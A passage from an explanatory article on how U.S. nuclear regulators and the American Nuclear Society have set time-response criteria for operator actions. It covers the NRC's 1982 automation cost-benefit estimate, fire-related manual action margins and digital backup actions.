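Kozinsky and colleagues proposed a computer model that simulates how operators detect a fault, choose a response, carry it out and recover from errors. It produces a distribution of the time operators take to complete the action correctly, including time lost to mistakes. The model's prediction for a relief valve failure roughly agreed with plant records, but this was a very limited test because it covered only one fault.

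The NRC's current method, IDHEAS-ECA, calculates the probability of a mistake separately from the probability of acting too late, and combines them in the last step. It bases the probability of a mistake on the ways people could fail to detect the problem, understand it, decide, act or work together. A designer can use the separate figures to see which remedy would help. For the relief valve, a larger time margin would help if the crew has 5 minutes, but if it has 20 minutes, better displays or training would help much more.

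### From design rule to tracking

The society published its standard, ANSI/ANS-58.8, *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions*, in 1984. Like the drafts, it used time tests to decide whether an operator could perform an action or the designer had to automate it or redesign the system.

The working group then checked the time tests against newer industry data. The 1991 conference paper *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions* describes this work and adds that the NRC hoped to use the revised standard to settle its own open question about operator actions.

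ANS published the revision as *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994). It covered accidents that trigger an automatic shutdown, and its minimum times were meant to fall within the range of measured response times. The times were intended for plant design, and ANS warned against using them to set times in procedures or training. A company could therefore meet the standard without timing its own crews.

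ANS reaffirmed this edition in 2001, 2008 and 2017, so it stayed in force for a quarter of a century. By then most American reactors had been running for decades, and few companies were designing new ones. Unlike a new design, an operating plant can lose a time margin that was adequate when it opened, because of a new pump, a revised procedure or a smaller crew.

The current edition, ANS's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), sets out how a company should identify every manual action with a time limit, calculate the limit, validate that operators can meet it, and then track and document the action. It covers actions that the plant's licence depends on as well as those in the accident analysis. ANS reaffirmed it in October 2024.

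### Why the NRC did not require more automation

While the society worked on its standard, the NRC considered ordering existing plants to automate more operator actions. It labeled the question generic issue B-17, and in March 1982 it estimated what such an order would achieve.

The estimate assumed that automatic safety controls fail about once in 10,000 demands, while trained operators fail about once in 100 under the stress of the first phase of an accident and about once in 1,000 later. On those figures, operators are about 100 times as likely to fail as automatic controls early in an accident and 10 times as likely afterwards.

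The benefit still came out small. The NRC put the total risk from all 143 plants over their remaining lives at 280,000 person-rem, a measure of radiation dose added up over everyone exposed. It blamed operator error for 40% of this, or 112,000, and divided that equally between the early and late phases. It assumed that operators perform 10% of early actions and that an order would automate half of those. For the late phase the shares were 50% and 20%. The published savings match this calculation:

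$$\begin{aligned}\text{early: } & 56{,}000 \times 0.10 \times 0.5 \times 0.99 \approx 2{,}800\\ \text{late: } & 56{,}000 \times 0.50 \times 0.2 \times 0.90 \approx 5{,}000\end{aligned}$$

The last factor in each line is the share of failures that automation would remove. The savings totaled 7,800 person-rem, less than 3% of the total risk.

The total cost would be $72 million. Equipment and installation would account for $53.7 million, at $500,000 for each older plant and $250,000 for each newer one, which already had to automate some of these actions. Design work would cost $14.3 million and the NRC's work $4 million. This works out to about $9,200 for each person-rem avoided.

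The calculation looks too pessimistic about automation. If the 112,000 person-rem already represents only the operators' errors, then automating half of their early actions should remove about half of the early risk. Multiplying by 10% as well seems to count the operators' share twice. Without the 10% and 50% factors, the saving would be about 38,000 person-rem, and the cost would fall to $1,900 per person-rem avoided. However, the estimate also favored automation by leaving out any cost or danger from unneeded activations.

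The NRC said that a more detailed analysis could change the result by a factor of 10 to 100 in either direction. It gave the issue medium priority and planned to repeat the analysis once the Oak Ridge work had produced specific criteria.

In 2000 it closed the issue without new requirements because of changes that plants had made since 1978. Operators had better training, stricter licensing, and simulators that matched their own plants. Under new emergency procedures, they responded to symptoms, such as a falling water level, without having to identify the accident first. Every operating plant had also completed a study of its own accident risks.

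These are good reasons to expect fewer mistakes. The new procedures in particular shorten diagnosis, the part of a response that most often goes wrong. But they don't show that operators had become as reliable as automatic controls. If better training had cut early failures from 1 in 100 to 1 in 500, automation would still have been 20 times as reliable, based on the NRC's figures. The NRC's summary of the decision contains no new estimate of the benefit and doesn't mention the society's revised standard. The decision makes most sense as a judgement that each plant could find and fix its own weak points more cheaply than all of them could comply with one order.

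### Extra time for actions during a fire

Fires later forced the NRC to specify how large a time margin should be. In 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama damaged the cables of safety systems that were meant to back each other up. Rules from 1980 required older plants to keep such cables apart, either with a barrier that resists fire for three hours or with a weaker separation plus fire detectors and automatic suppression.

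In the early 1990s, a widely used barrier material turned out not to last as long as it should. Instead of replacing it, some companies planned, without the NRC's approval, to send operators to work valves and switches by hand during a fire. Many others had relied on such actions earlier.

The NRC's *Fire Protection Program* (2005), a proposed rule, would have allowed these actions where a plant also had detectors and automatic suppression. The company would have had to show that an action was feasible by having at least one randomly chosen crew complete it in time. It would also have had to show that the action was reliable, which required a margin of extra time because a demonstration can't reproduce smoke, heat or a jammed valve, and another crew may be slower.

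The NRC looked for data to set the extra time and found none that applied, so it asked a panel of experts, who recommended at least twice the demonstrated time. If a crew needs 15 minutes in the demonstration, the plant should stay safe for at least 30. The NRC also asked for comments on a range of two to four times, and on adding a minimum of perhaps 10 minutes to very short actions. Doubling a three-minute task adds only three minutes, and a single delay, such as a locked door, could use up all of that.

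Whether a factor of two is enough depends on how much the crews' times vary. As the opening section's table shows, when the available time is twice the median response time, people are late in 0.7% of cases with the narrower spread and 8% with the wider one. But a single randomly chosen crew may be faster than the median, and allowing for that raises the figures to 4% and 16%. The proposal would have required companies to repeat the demonstrations periodically, which would reduce this problem if different crews took part.

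The NRC withdrew the proposal in 2006, so the factor of two never became a rule. The approach remained as guidance in *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions in Response to Fire*, which has the same title as the draft guide issued with the proposal.

### Digital controls and new reactors

Digital safety systems have given operators a new role as a backup. A plant has several copies of its protection system in case one breaks, but if they run the same software, one error could disable them all. The company running the plant therefore needs a different way to start the safety equipment, and it may propose that an operator do it.

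The NRC's *Human Factors Engineering* (2016), the plan its staff follow to review control rooms, lists three kinds of actions that need special attention: these backup actions, actions credited in the analysis of design basis accidents, and actions that the plant's probabilistic analysis identifies as important to risk. Earlier versions of the guidance concentrated on the last group, but experience showed that this left out actions that the safety case relied on even though they contributed little to the calculated risk.

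For a new reactor, NRC staff review how the designer took account of people throughout the design, including the displays, alarms and controls operators will use. At an existing plant, they may do a new review if a change could matter to safety and affects what operators do, the order or timing of their actions, or their workload. The NRC gives the example of a company that wants to replace an automatic action with a manual one. This may save the cost of maintaining the automatic equipment, but the company must show that its crews can do the job in the time that was available for the automatic action.
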